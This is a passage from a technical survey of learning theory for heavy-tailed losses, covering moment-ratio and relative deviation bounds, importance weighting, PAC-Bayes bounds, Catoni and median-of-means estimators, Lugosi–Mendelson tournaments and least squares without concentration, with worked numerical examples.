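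Vapnik had published the one-sided results in two books, with slightly different constants. Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri report that the proofs in both seem to be incorrect. In one, a key inequality involves an integral over only part of the domain, so it doesn't follow from the assumption. In the other, they could not justify several steps of a Lagrange multiplier argument. The theorems still hold, because Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri prove them with a different technique.

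*Relative Deviation Margin Bounds* (Cortes, Mohri and Suresh, 2020) improves the result for $p < 2$ by replacing $\sqrt A$ with a term of order $A^{(p-1)/p}$. At $p = 1.5$ the square root becomes a cube root. The published constant is about ten times larger, though, so the new bound is better only when $\log N$ exceeds roughly 16,000. The paper also proves a version that replaces $N$ with a covering number, the number of functions needed to approximate every loss in the class to within $\rho/2$ on the examples. This version adds $\rho$ to the bound but can handle classes for which $N$ is too large.

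### The moment ratio

All these bounds have the form $R - \hat R \le a\,M_p^{1/p}$, where $a$ depends on the class, $n$, $\delta$ and $p$. The unknown moment on the right is awkward, and Vapnik removed it by assuming a bound on the moment ratio, $M_p^{1/p}/R$. If this ratio is at most $\tau$ for every predictor in the class, then $R - \hat R \le a\tau R$, and when $a\tau < 1$,

$$R \le \frac{\hat R}{1 - a\tau}.$$

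The true risk is then at most a fixed multiple of the empirical risk. The assumption does not depend on the loss's units, so measuring the loss in cents instead of dollars leaves $\tau$ unchanged.

The ratio is never below 1. At $p = 2$ it is $\sqrt 3$ for squared normal noise and 1.15 for the Pareto loss with tail $t^{-3}$. With $d = 10$, a million examples and $\delta = 0.05$, $a$ is 0.051, so if every predictor in a class has a ratio of at most $\sqrt 3$, each one's risk is at most 10% above its empirical risk.

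A loss of $C$ that occurs with probability $q$, and is zero otherwise, has moment ratio

$$\frac{(C^pq)^{1/p}}{Cq} = q^{-(p-1)/p},$$

which is $1/\sqrt q$ at $p = 2$. The size $C$ has cancelled. If the loss occurs once in 10,000 examples, the ratio is 100, whether $C$ is a dollar or a trillion dollars. A bound on the moment ratio therefore limits how rare the important losses are, and puts no limit on how large they are. Adding an ordinary loss of 1 to every example makes the ratio depend on $C$, but it still stays below $1/\sqrt q$.

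The table illustrates this for the same class and sample size. The last column gives the rarest loss of this kind for which the bound is finite.

| $p$ | $a$ | Moment ratio must be below | Rarest loss covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.45 | 2.2 | 1 in 11 |
| 2 | 0.051 | 19 | 1 in 380 |
| 3 | 0.031 | 33 | 1 in 190 |
| 4 | 0.028 | 36 | 1 in 120 |

These figures are pessimistic. A million examples contain about 2,600 losses of a kind that occurs once in 380 draws on average, which should be plenty for a class with VC dimension 10. For a single predictor, the one-sided inequality for non-negative losses gives a finite bound once the expected number of such losses in the sample reaches six.

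The assumption limits how much rare events can contribute to the risk. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an event of probability $q$ contributes at most $\sqrt{M_2\,q}$, which is at most a fraction $\tau\sqrt q$ of the risk. Assuming $\tau = 10$ therefore means assuming that no one-in-a-million event accounts for more than 1% of any predictor's risk, which a sample of a few thousand can't confirm.

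### Importance weighting

Importance weighting is the main application of these bounds, partly because the moment is sometimes known there. If the learner knows both distributions, it can calculate the moments of the weight $w$ without looking at the sample. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, published in 2010, show that

$$\mathbb{E}[w^2] = 2^{D_2},$$

where $D_2$ is the Rényi divergence of order 2, a measure of how far the target distribution is from the sampling distribution. If the original loss lies in $[0,1]$, the second moment of the weighted loss is at most $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ for every predictor. One number therefore covers the whole class. The weights don't make the class any richer either, because multiplying all the losses by the same positive function leaves their pseudo-dimension (a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions) unchanged.

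The bound in the 2010 paper shrinks like $n^{-3/8}$, which is slower than necessary. Shalizi (2012), in *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"*, traces the slow rate to a simplification that replaces the logarithmic factor with a power of $\varepsilon$. Keeping the logarithm gives a rate close to $n^{-1/2}$. Some dependence on $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ is unavoidable, however. For bounded weights whose variance is not too small relative to their maximum, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri prove that if some predictor has a loss of 1 everywhere, the largest gap is at least $\sqrt{(\mathbb{E}[w^2]-1)/(4n)}$ with probability at least a fixed positive constant.

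Shalizi's example has two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 0.05. The distributions are almost the same, but the importance weights have no maximum, so Hoeffding's inequality gives no bound. The second moment of the weights is $e^{0.0025}$, about 1.0025, so the bound that uses it is nearly as good as if the distributions were identical.

A difference in spread can do far more damage. Let the target be normal with standard deviation 1 and the sampling distribution be normal with the same mean and a smaller standard deviation $s$. The weight at distance $x$ from the mean grows like $e^{x^2(1/s^2-1)/2}$, and the probability of sampling a point that far out falls roughly like $e^{-x^2/(2s^2)}$. Combining the two gives

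$$\Pr[w > t] \approx t^{-1/(1-s^2)}$$

up to slowly varying factors. So weights between two normal distributions can have a power tail. The second moment is finite only if $s^2 > 1/2$, that is, if $s$ is above about 0.71, and it then equals $s^2/\sqrt{2s^2-1}$. At $s = 0.75$ it is 1.59. At $s = 0.3$ it is infinite and the tail exponent is 1.1, where even estimating a single mean can take an impossible amount of data.

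Cortes, Mansour and Mohri tried both ratios in a two-dimensional classification problem with mixtures of normal distributions. Learning succeeded fairly quickly at a ratio of 0.75, but at 0.3 the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training examples.

At $s = 0.1$, nearly all of 10,000 sampled points lie within four standard deviations of the mean, a distance of 0.4 on the target's scale. Only 31% of the target distribution lies that close. A predictor with a loss of 1 everywhere has a risk of 1, but its weighted empirical risk is usually around 0.3, because the sample contains almost no points from where the rest of the target distribution lies. Capping the weights would bound them but would not add points from that region.

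### A one-sided bound without an envelope

The relative deviation bounds count the ways in which a class can split a sample. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice instead use the Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_n$ of the losses. Suppose $M_p(h) \le M$ for every predictor in a countable class, for some $p$ above 1 and at most 2. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor then satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + 2\mathfrak R_n + M^{1/p}\left(\frac{p}{p-1}\cdot\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{(p-1)/p}.$$

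The last term is exactly the one-sided error for a single predictor. All the extra cost of covering the class is in $2\mathfrak R_n$.

The proof applies their version of McDiarmid's inequality to the largest gap $G$ between risk and empirical risk. This doesn't require a moment of the envelope, the largest loss in the class, because the inequality depends only on how much $G$ could rise if one example were different. Let $h'$ be the predictor that attains (or nearly attains) the highest value of $G$ that any replacement for the $k$-th example could produce. Since losses are non-negative, putting the actual example $z_k$ back lowers the gap of $h'$ by at most $L(h', z_k)/n$, so replacing $z_k$ can raise $G$ by at most that amount. Since $h'$ depends only on the other examples, the $p$-th moment of $L(h', z_k)$ is at most $M$.

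In linear regression with absolute error, for example, the predictors are $h(x) = v \cdot x$ for vectors $v$ of length at most $W$. Absolute error has Lipschitz constant 1, so the contraction argument bounds $\mathfrak R_n$ by the complexity of the predictors, which is at most $W\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2/n}$ and does not depend on the noise. For $W = 1$, $\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 = 1$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the complexity term adds 0.02. The last term adds 0.049 if $M_2 \le 4$, or 0.24 if the learner knows only that $M_{1.5} \le 4$, which allows the noise to have infinite variance.

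A bound on $M_p$ does not by itself make $\mathfrak R_n$ small. If a class can produce every pattern of zero and one losses on every sample, all moments of its losses are at most 1, but its Rademacher complexity is 1/2 at every sample size. Unlike the relative deviation bounds, this generalization bound also requires the same $M$ for every predictor, so it excludes the class of $h_q$.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

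In a PAC-Bayes bound, the learner fixes a prior $\pi$, a probability distribution over predictors, before seeing the data. After seeing the data, it chooses a posterior $\rho$, another distribution over predictors, and draws a predictor from $\rho$ for each prediction. The guarantee holds for every posterior at once, and its error term grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)$, which measures how far the posterior is from the prior. For a finite class $H$ with a uniform prior, a posterior that puts all its weight on one predictor has divergence $\log|H|$, the same term that appears in the union bound.

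David McAllester's original bounds assumed losses in $[0,1]$. For non-negative losses with $M_2(h) \le M$ for every predictor, *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) gives a short proof that needs no maximum. The proof of the one-sided inequality for a single mean already shows that, for each fixed $h$ and every $\lambda > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{n\lambda(R(h)-\hat R(h))}\right] \le e^{n\lambda^2M/2}.$$

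The link from one predictor to all posteriors is a general inequality: for any function $g$ of the predictor, $\mathbb{E}_\rho[g] \le \mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi) + \log\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^g]$. Taking $g = n\lambda(R-\hat R) - n\lambda^2M/2$ and applying Markov's inequality to $\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^g]$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every posterior,

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[R] \le \mathbb{E}_\rho[\hat R] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\log(1/\delta)}{n\lambda} + \frac{\lambda M}{2}.$$

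The best $\lambda$ would make the error $\sqrt{2M(\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\log(1/\delta))/n}$, but that $\lambda$ depends on the posterior, and the learner has to fix $\lambda$ before seeing the data. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) removes this restriction. Its bound also uses the squared losses in the sample, though it still needs a second-moment assumption.

The rate can improve when higher moments are bounded. In *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments*, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues (2024) assume a known bound on $M_p$ for every predictor. By treating losses above a threshold separately, they obtain an error of order $n^{-(p-1)/p}$, which improves from $n^{-1/2}$ at $p = 2$ towards $1/n$ as $p$ grows. For $p > 2$ this rate is faster than the $1/\sqrt n$ of the relative deviation bounds, but only because the new bound compares the risk with a multiple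 of the empirical risk. For $p = 4$, $M_4 \le 1$, $n = 10{,}000$, $\delta = 0.05$ and a divergence of 20, one choice of their parameters bounds the risk by 0.033 plus 1.39 times the empirical risk. The empirical risk in this bound counts losses above the threshold as zero, so the assumed moment has to account for them.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues compare this with two earlier approaches. Alquier and Guedj (2018) assumed a bound on the $p$-th moment about the mean, which can be much smaller than $M_p$. Their generalization bound, however, depends on $1/\delta$ instead of $\log(1/\delta)$ and uses a different divergence between prior and posterior. Haddouche and colleagues (2021) assumed a known maximum loss $K(h)$ for each predictor, but no common maximum for the class. When the losses have a common maximum, their bounds shrink more slowly than McAllester's.

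*Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* makes an assumption similar to that of Haddouche and colleagues. The outputs of each predictor $h$ have size at most $a_h$, the loss is Lipschitz in the output with constant $K$, and an output of zero has the same loss whatever the outcome. Hoeffding's lemma then applies to each predictor separately, and the term $\lambda M/2$ becomes

$$\frac{1}{n\lambda}\log\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\pi}\left[e^{n\lambda^2K^2a_h^2/2}\right].$$

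This is finite only if the prior gives very little weight to predictors with large outputs. For linear predictors with inputs of length at most $r$ and a normal prior of variance $\sigma^2$ on each coefficient, this requires $n\lambda^2K^2r^2\sigma^2 < 1$. The paper then turns the guarantee for random draws from the posterior into one for the single predictor at the posterior mean by adding a penalty that depends on the smoothness of the loss and the predictors.

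Both of these approaches require each predictor's loss to be bounded over all examples, but they don't require one bound that holds for every predictor. They therefore don't cover squared error with normal noise or any loss with a power tail. The second-moment bound above allows the loss to be unbounded across examples as well as across predictors, provided that $M$ is finite and the learner knows it.

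## How can a learner minimise a robust estimate of its risk?

The one-sided bounds don't protect ERM from a single very large loss, which can make it reject the best predictor $h^*$. An obvious remedy is to keep the recipe and change the estimate. For every predictor $h$, the learner computes a robust estimate $\tilde R(h)$ of its risk, for instance by median-of-means or Catoni's method, and chooses the predictor $\tilde h$ with the smallest estimate. The factor-two argument works for any estimate, so

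$$R(\tilde h) - R(h^*) \le 2 \sup_{h \in H} |R(h) - \tilde R(h)|.$$

For a finite class, a union bound extends the guarantee for a single predictor to all predictors at once, so the learner can pick the one with the smallest estimated risk. Suppose every loss has variance at most 1, and let $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$. With Catoni's estimator, the excess risk is then at most 0.092 for a thousand predictors and 0.12 for a million.

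Infinite classes are harder because the usual substitutes for the union bound rely on the fact that the difference between two empirical risks is itself an average, so tools for averages also apply to comparisons between predictors. Medians lack this property. Suppose three blocks give $h$ average losses of 0, 3 and 4, and give $h'$ average losses of 1, 2 and 5. The median is 3 for $h$ and 2 for $h'$, so $h'$ looks better, yet $h$ has the smaller loss on two of the three blocks. In 2015, Brownlees and colleagues still described bounding the excess risk of a median-of-means minimizer in terms of the richness of its class as a challenge, and they used Catoni's estimator instead.

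### Minimizing Catoni's estimate

Catoni's estimate of the risk of $h$ is the number $y$ at which

$$S_h(y) = \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^n \psi\big(\lambda(L(h,z_i) - y)\big)$$

equals zero. The learner uses the same $\lambda$ for every predictor and has to know a number $v$ that bounds the variance of every loss in the class.

The estimate is the solution of an equation, so it is hard to control over a whole class. The proof avoids this by fixing one level $y_0$ slightly above $R(h^*)$. With high probability, the estimate for $h^*$ is below $y_0$. The estimate for $\tilde h$ is no larger, so $S_{\tilde h}(y_0) \le 0$. At a fixed level, $S_h(y_0)$ is an ordinary average, and because $\psi$ never changes faster than its argument, predictors with similar losses have similar values of $S_h(y_0)$. Chaining therefore shows that the expectation of $S_h(y_0)$ at $h = \tilde h$ cannot be far above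 zero. Catoni's inequalities for $\psi$ turn this into an upper bound on $R(\tilde h)$.

The first theorem measures the richness of the class with two distances between losses: the root-mean-square difference $d$ and the largest difference $D$ on any example. Let $N_d(s)$ be the number of losses needed to approximate every loss in the class to within $s$ in the distance $d$, and define $N_D(s)$ in the same way. The theorem uses two complexity measures. Up to constants, $\gamma_2(d)$ is at most $\int\sqrt{\log N_d(s)}\,ds$ and $\gamma_1(D)$ is at most $\int \log N_D(s)\,ds$. For $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)/(nv)}$ and $n$ large enough, with probability at least $1-3\delta$,

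$$R(\tilde h) - R(h^*) \le 12\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + C\log(2/\delta)\left(\frac{\gamma_2(d)}{\sqrt n} + \frac{\gamma_1(D)}{n}\right),$$

where $C$ is a universal constant. The first term alone is 0.34 for $v = 1$, $n = 10{,}000$ and an overall failure probability of 0.05, nearly four times the whole bound for a thousand predictors above.

Like the first theorem of Fang and colleagues, this one requires $D$ to be finite, which holds for absolute error with bounded predictions. The learner then needs only a known bound on $\mathbb{E}[y^2]$. For squared error $D$ is infinite, and a second theorem replaces the complexity term with

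$$C\max(\Gamma_\delta, \Delta_d)\sqrt{\frac{\log(8/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\Delta_d$ is the largest distance $d$ between two losses in the class, and $\Gamma_\delta$ is a level that the complexity $\gamma_2$, measured on the sample itself, exceeds with probability at most $\delta/8$. Squared error then requires a known bound on $\mathbb{E}[y^4]$, and the result contains a power of $1/\delta$ in a term that becomes negligible as $n$ grows.

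Brownlees and colleagues also apply their method to *k*-means clustering, which represents a distribution by $k$ centres and takes the distance to the nearest centre as the loss. The method's excess risk falls like $n^{-1/2}$ if the data have a finite second moment and the learner knows bounds on the variance and on how far out the best centres lie. Telgarsky and Dasgupta's earlier bound for ordinary *k*-means falls like $n^{-1/2+2/p}$ when $p$ moments are finite, so it doesn't shrink for $p = 4$.

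In the same paper, Brownlees and colleagues tested both applications in simulations. The regression data have five strongly correlated normal inputs and centred Pareto noise with tail exponent $\alpha$. The clustering data are points in the plane from four groups, and their coordinates also have Pareto tails. They ran 1,000 replications for each exponent and sample size. The table shows the excess risk of the ordinary method divided by that of the Catoni version, for $n = 500$.

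| Tail exponent $\alpha$ | Least squares | *k*-means |
|---|---|---|
| 2.01 | 3.2 | 64 |
| 3.01 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 4.01 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| 5.01 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| 6.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

The Catoni version did better in every setting, including the other sample sizes from 50 to 1,000. But both experiments use squared distances, which have finite variance only when $\alpha$ exceeds 4. The theorems therefore cover only the rows where the gain is 20% or less, and the larger gains have so far been shown only in experiments.

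### Choosing among estimates from separate blocks

Hsu and Sabato (2013), in *Loss minimization and parameter estimation with heavy tails*, apply median-of-means to the fitted predictors instead of to their risks. The learner splits the sample into $k$ blocks and fits a coefficient vector on each with an ordinary method such as least squares. For each vector, it finds the smallest ball centred there that contains more than half of the $k$ vectors, and it returns the vector whose ball has the smallest radius.

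Suppose more than half of the vectors lie within $r$ of the best one, $w^*$. Any two of these good vectors are at most $2r$ apart, so the ball around the chosen vector has radius at most $2r$. This ball contains more than half of the vectors, so it must contain a good one, and the chosen vector therefore lies within $3r$ of $w^*$. If each block succeeds with probability at least 3/4, the selection fails with probability at most $e^{-k/8}$, the same bound as for a single mean.

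The method needs a loss for which a small excess risk is equivalent to a small distance from $w^*$. Hsu and Sabato therefore assume that the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is bounded above and below. For least squares, their bounds match existing rates without requiring the noise or inputs to be bounded or sub-Gaussian. Lugosi and Mendelson (2016), in *Risk minimization by median-of-means tournaments*, note that this result requires slightly more than four finite moments.

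This is the easiest robust method to run, since it requires only $k$ ordinary fits and a table of distances. Its weakness is that each fit uses only $n/k$ examples. With $d$ coefficients and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, a block's error is of order $\sigma\sqrt{dk/n}$, so the argument gives an error bound of order $\sigma\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)/n}$. The benchmark for normal data is of order $\sigma\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$. For $d = 100$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the first rate is about 3.5 times the second. Each block must also contain more examples than there are coefficients.

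### Tournaments

Lugosi and Mendelson's tournaments reach the benchmark by comparing predictors directly. The method applies to squared error over a convex class, which contains every weighted average of its members. It splits the sample into three equal parts, one for each round, and uses a target distance $r$. Lugosi and Mendelson describe the rounds in their 2019 survey.

The learner uses the first part of the sample to decide which pairs of predictors are far enough apart to compare. For two predictors $g$ and $h$, it averages $|g(x) - h(x)|$ over small blocks and takes the median of the averages. This median, called a "distance oracle", estimates the root-mean-square distance between $g$ and $h$ up to constant factors, unless they are closer than about $r$. This guarantee requires that, for some $q > 2$, the $q$-th root of the $q$-th moment of every such difference be at most a fixed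 multiple of its root-mean-square size.

On the second part, every pair of predictors that are far enough apart plays a match. The learner compares their average squared errors on each of $k$ blocks, and the predictor with the smaller error on most blocks wins. If two predictors are too close, the result is a draw. A predictor qualifies if it loses no match.

When $h$ plays against $h^*$, the difference in their errors on a block of $m$ examples is

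$$\frac1m\sum_i (h(x_i)-h^*(x_i))^2 + \frac2m\sum_i (h(x_i)-h^*(x_i))(h^*(x_i)-y_i).$$

The square of the noise cancels, as in least squares. The first sum is positive, and the second has a non-negative expectation because the class is convex, so only the second sum's random fluctuation can favour $h$. If $h$ is far from $h^*$ and the blocks are large enough, the first sum outweighs this fluctuation on 99% of the blocks. So $h^*$ beats every distant predictor, and all qualifiers lie close to $h^*$.

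A predictor can be close to the best one in the class and still have a large excess risk. Suppose the class consists of the constant predictions from 0 to 1, and the outcome is always 100. The best prediction is 1. The squared distance between 0.9 and 1 is only 0.01, but the excess risk of predicting 0.9 is 19.8.

The last round removes such predictors. Each qualifier $h$ plays a "home match" against every other qualifier $g$, in which the learner averages $(g(x)-h(x))(h(x)-y)$ over each block of the third part. The home side wins if most of these averages are above a small negative threshold of order $-r^2$. A predictor that wins all its home matches wins the tournament. For $g = h^*$, the rule works because

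$$R(h) - R(h^*) \le -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(h^*(x)-h(x))(h(x)-y)\big],$$

so a predictor that wins at home against $h^*$ has an excess risk of order $r^2$ at most. In the example, the prediction 0.9 scores $0.1 \times (0.9 - 100) = -9.91$ at home against 1 and loses. The best predictor wins all its home matches, again because the class is convex, so with high probability there is a winner.

This must hold for infinitely many pairs at once. For one pair, most blocks give the right answer except with probability exponentially small in $k$. The union bound extends this to a finite set of exponentially many pairs, chosen so that every other pair is close to one in the set. Some blocks that are right for a pair in the set may be wrong for a nearby pair, but the fraction of such blocks always lies between 0 and 1, so McDiarmid's inequality and the Rademacher complexity can control it even if the losses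 are unbounded. The median still gives the right answer as long as these blocks remain a minority.

Linear regression shows the gain. Let $y = t_0\cdot x + \xi$, where $x$ has $d$ uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1 and $\xi$ is symmetric noise, independent of $x$, with variance $\sigma^2$. For least squares, Lugosi and Mendelson's guarantee is

$$\|\hat t - t_0\| \le \frac{C}{\delta}\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac dn}$$

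with probability at least $1 - \delta - 2e^{-cn}$. (Applying Chebyshev's inequality to the squared length of the noise term would improve $1/\delta$ to $1/\sqrt\delta$, which is still a power.) If the learner wants an error of order $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$, this guarantee has only a constant failure probability, which more data does not reduce. The tournament achieves

$$\|\hat t - t_0\| \le C\sigma\sqrt{\frac dn}$$

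with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-cd}$, and Lugosi and Mendelson argue that no method can have a failure probability of a smaller order at this accuracy. Least squares achieves the same only when the noise and inputs are sub-Gaussian.

The constants may be large. In a closely related tournament for the mean of a random vector, the proved error bound is at least 960 times $\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)/n}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. For 100 uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1 and $n = 10{,}000$, the bound is 96, while the plain average has a typical error of 0.1. Lugosi and Mendelson chose these constants to keep the proof simple, so they are a poor guide to how the method would perform.

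### From tournaments to gradient steps

A tournament is useful for proving that good learners exist, but it is hardly practical as an algorithm because it compares pairs of predictors. With ten coefficients and ten candidate values for each, there are $10^{10}$ predictors and about $5 \times 10^{19}$ pairs.

In *Learning from MOM's principles*, Lecué and Lerasle (2017) simplified the procedure with an idea that Lucien Le Cam introduced in the 1970s. For each predictor $h$, the learner finds all the predictors that beat $h$ in a median-of-means comparison and measures the distance from $h$ to the farthest of them. It returns the $h$ for which this distance is smallest. This predictor is also the winner of a tournament, but the learner still has to search over all pairs of predictors.

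Their starting point leads to something more practical. The best predictor $h^*$ minimizes $\max_g\,[R(h) - R(g)]$, because this maximum is just the excess risk of $h$. The learner can replace the difference in risks by its median-of-means estimate:

$$\tilde h = \arg\min_{h \in H}\; \max_{g \in H}\; \mathrm{MoM}\big[L(h,z) - L(g,z)\big].$$

*Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (Lecué and Lerasle, 2017) develops this minimax estimator and fits it by gradient steps. At each step, the learner finds the block on which the average difference in loss between the current $h$ and the current challenger $g$ is the median. It then uses only that block to take a descent step in $h$ and an ascent step in $g$. An example with a very large loss makes its block's average extreme, so that block is rarely the median and the example rarely affects a step. Almost any ERM algorithm has a version of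 this kind. Lecué and Lerasle report that these versions can be faster than the originals, because each gradient uses only part of the data.

They tried many such algorithms on the LASSO, which is least squares with a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients that sets many of them to zero. In one simulation, adding a single outlier ruined the ordinary LASSO's estimate. The median-of-means versions improved considerably when the learner drew new random blocks at every step. With fixed blocks, an ordinary example that shares a block with an outlier is permanently left out of the fit.

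The median-of-means LASSO also has stronger theoretical guarantees than the ordinary LASSO. Suppose only $s$ of $d$ coefficients are non-zero and the noise has slightly more than two finite moments. The squared error of the median-of-means LASSO is then of order $s\log(ed/s)/n$, except with probability exponentially small in $s\log(ed/s)$. The ordinary LASSO's guarantee has $s\log(ed)$ in place of $s\log(ed/s)$, which is about 102 instead of 79 for $d = 10{,}000$ and $s = 10$. Its failure probability falls only like a power of $n$, roughly $1/n$ if the noise has four moments. The median-of-means version also tolerates a number of arbitrarily corrupted examples proportional to $s\log(ed/s)$. The number of blocks should depend on $s$, which is unknown, so Lecué and Lerasle choose it by Lepski's method.

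Some alternatives that change the loss itself require less computation. Minimizing the Huber loss is a convex problem, and the method is robust to extreme outcomes. It fails when even one example has a grossly wrong input, because the input multiplies that example's influence on the fit. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) averages a Catoni-type transformation of each loss for transformers with heavy-tailed inputs, but its theorem for multi-layer transformers bounds the excess risk in the transformed loss, not the original one.

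### A uniform bound for median-of-means

The challenge from 2015 was to show that the median-of-means estimate is accurate for a whole class at once. Lugosi and Mendelson, among others, showed this for losses with finite variance, with an error that depends on the Rademacher complexity. Høgsgaard and Paudice (2025), in *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means*, extend this to losses with infinite variance and state an explicit sample size.

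They assume that the $p$-th moment of every loss about its mean is at most $v$, for some $p$ above 1 and at most 2. They also assume that a finite set of $N$ functions approximates the class, in a weak sense suited to the median. For each predictor, some function in the set must be close to its loss, on average, within all but 0.32% of the blocks. The set may depend on the sample, and it may fail to exist with small probability. A sample size of order

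$$\left(\frac{v}{\varepsilon^p}\right)^{1/(p-1)}\big(\log N + \log(1/\delta)\big)$$

then makes every estimate accurate to within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. This is the sample size for a single mean, with $\log N$ added to $\log(1/\delta)$.

The proof compares the real sample with a second, imagined one. If the estimate for some predictor is wrong, at least half of its block averages are wrong in the real sample, while almost all are right in the imagined one. Because the two samples have the same distribution, tossing a coin to decide whether to swap each pair of matching blocks leaves their joint distribution unchanged. These coin tosses would almost never put nearly all the wrong blocks in one sample. The proof also uses a third sample, whose block averages replace the true mean.

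The constants are very large, as Høgsgaard and Paudice acknowledge. For $p = 2$, $v = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the theorem requires at least 7,002 blocks of 10.24 million examples each, or about 72 billion examples in total. A single predictor requires 9,600 examples at $\delta = 0.05$.

The first application is *k*-means with no limit on the data or the centres. An earlier bound for the plain average requires a finite kurtosis and has a sample size proportional to

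$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta}\big(dk\log k + \log(1/\delta)\big),$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the data. The median-of-means bound removes the factor $1/\delta$, which is a million for $\delta = 10^{-6}$, at the price of an extra $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. It measures the error relative to the variance of the data and the risk of the centres, since no absolute error could hold for centres arbitrarily far away.

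The second application is linear regression with coefficient vectors of length at most $W \ge 1$ and any continuous loss. If the loss has Lipschitz constant $K$, the sample size is of order $\varepsilon^{-p/(p-1)}\,(d\log(WK/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta))$. For $p = 2$, this matches the known rate for the plain average with sub-exponential data, up to logarithms. Høgsgaard and Paudice state the theorem for independent inputs and outcomes, in which case the inputs would not help predict the outcomes. The restriction is probably unintended, because the size of their approximating set depends only on the average sizes of the inputs and outcomes.

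### Local minima and genuine extremes

Gradient descent can find the minimum of an average of convex losses because the average is also convex, but a median of convex losses generally isn't. Suppose three blocks have average losses $\theta^2$, $(\theta-3)^2$ and $(\theta-10)^2$ for a parameter $\theta$. Their median has its global minimum, 2.25, at $\theta = 1.5$ and another local minimum, 12.25, at $\theta = 6.5$. Gradient descent from $\theta = 8$ stops at the second. Catoni's objective can also have local minima, because $\psi$ flattens out for large losses.

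The bounds on excess risk hold for the exact minimizer, which a practical algorithm may not find. A uniform bound is still useful in that case because it covers every predictor in the class. Whatever $h$ the algorithm returns, its risk is at most $\mathrm{MoM}(h) + \varepsilon$. If the algorithm stops at a local minimum, $h$ can be a poor predictor, but the estimate of its risk remains valid.

The more serious objection is that a robust learner may ignore losses that matter. Suppose predictor $A$ always has a loss of 1, while $B$ has a loss of 1,000,000 with probability 1/100,000 and zero otherwise. $A$ has a risk of 1 and $B$ a risk of 10. A sample of a million examples contains about ten of $B$'s large losses, and ERM chooses $A$ in more than 99.9% of such samples. But median-of-means at $\delta = 0.05$ usually returns zero for $B$, as it did when estimating a single mean, so the robust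 learner usually chooses $B$. Comparing the two predictors block by block leads to the same choice, because $B$ has the smaller loss on every block without a large loss.

Catoni's estimator does better here if the learner knows the variance. For $v = 10^7$, the function $\psi$ hardly reduces the large losses, and the estimate for $B$ is about 0.93 times the number of large losses, so the learner chooses correctly. A learner who wrongly assumed $v = 1$ would estimate $B$'s risk at about 0.06 and choose $B$. The assumed variance therefore determines how much weight a rare loss gets.

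Whether a learner should ignore an extreme example depends on its source. Lecué and Lerasle distinguish corrupted records, which a learner should resist, from rare but important observations such as frauds or tumours, which it should detect. They also advise against cleaning the data beforehand, because an example can be typical for one predictor and extreme for another. Their algorithm scores how central each example is, based on the blocks that the gradient steps use. The fit has mostly ignored the examples with the lowest scores, so someone can check whether these are errors or real losses.

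## Can least squares succeed when sample averages do not concentrate?

Robust learners replace the sample average because one huge loss can distort it. Least squares, which is ERM with squared error, keeps the average, yet it can find a good predictor even when average losses are far from their expectations. Mendelson's *Learning without Concentration* explains why. Standard proofs show that the sample neither overestimates nor underestimates risks by much, but least squares over a convex class can succeed with a weaker guarantee.

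Let $h^*$ be the best predictor in the class, let $\xi = y - h^*(x)$ be the noise, and write $\|g\| = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[g(x)^2]}$ for the root-mean-square size of a function $g$. As in a tournament match, the average squared error of $h$ on the sample minus that of $h^*$ splits into two sums:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (h(x_i)-h^*(x_i))^2 \;-\; \frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i\,(h(x_i)-h^*(x_i)).$$

This difference is at most zero for the least-squares predictor $\hat h$, because least squares could also have chosen $h^*$. So if the difference is positive for every predictor further than $r$ from $h^*$, then $\hat h$ lies within $r$ of $h^*$. The first sum, the quadratic term, only has to be large enough, but noise can do harm through the second sum, the multiplier term.

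### One huge value can only help

In Mendelson's example, a random variable $Z$ has $|Z| = 2\sqrt n$ with probability $1/n^2$ and $|Z| = 1$ otherwise, for some $n \ge 100$. Its mean square is just above 1. For $n = 1{,}000$, the large value is about 63 and has probability one in a million. About one in a thousand samples of size $n$ contains it, and the average of $Z^2$ in such a sample is about 5.

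An estimate of the mean square to within 50% in both directions therefore fails with probability at least $1/(2n)$, so a proof that relies on such an estimate cannot reach an exponentially small failure probability. But the average of $Z^2$ never falls below half its expectation, because $Z^2$ is never below 1. For other variables the average of the squares can fall that low, but the probability of this decreases exponentially in $n$ if the fourth moment is at most a fixed multiple of the squared second moment (about 17 for $Z$). This follows from applying the one-sided inequality for non-negative losses to the squares.

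### The small-ball condition

A function $g$ satisfies the small-ball condition with constants $\kappa$ and $\beta$ if

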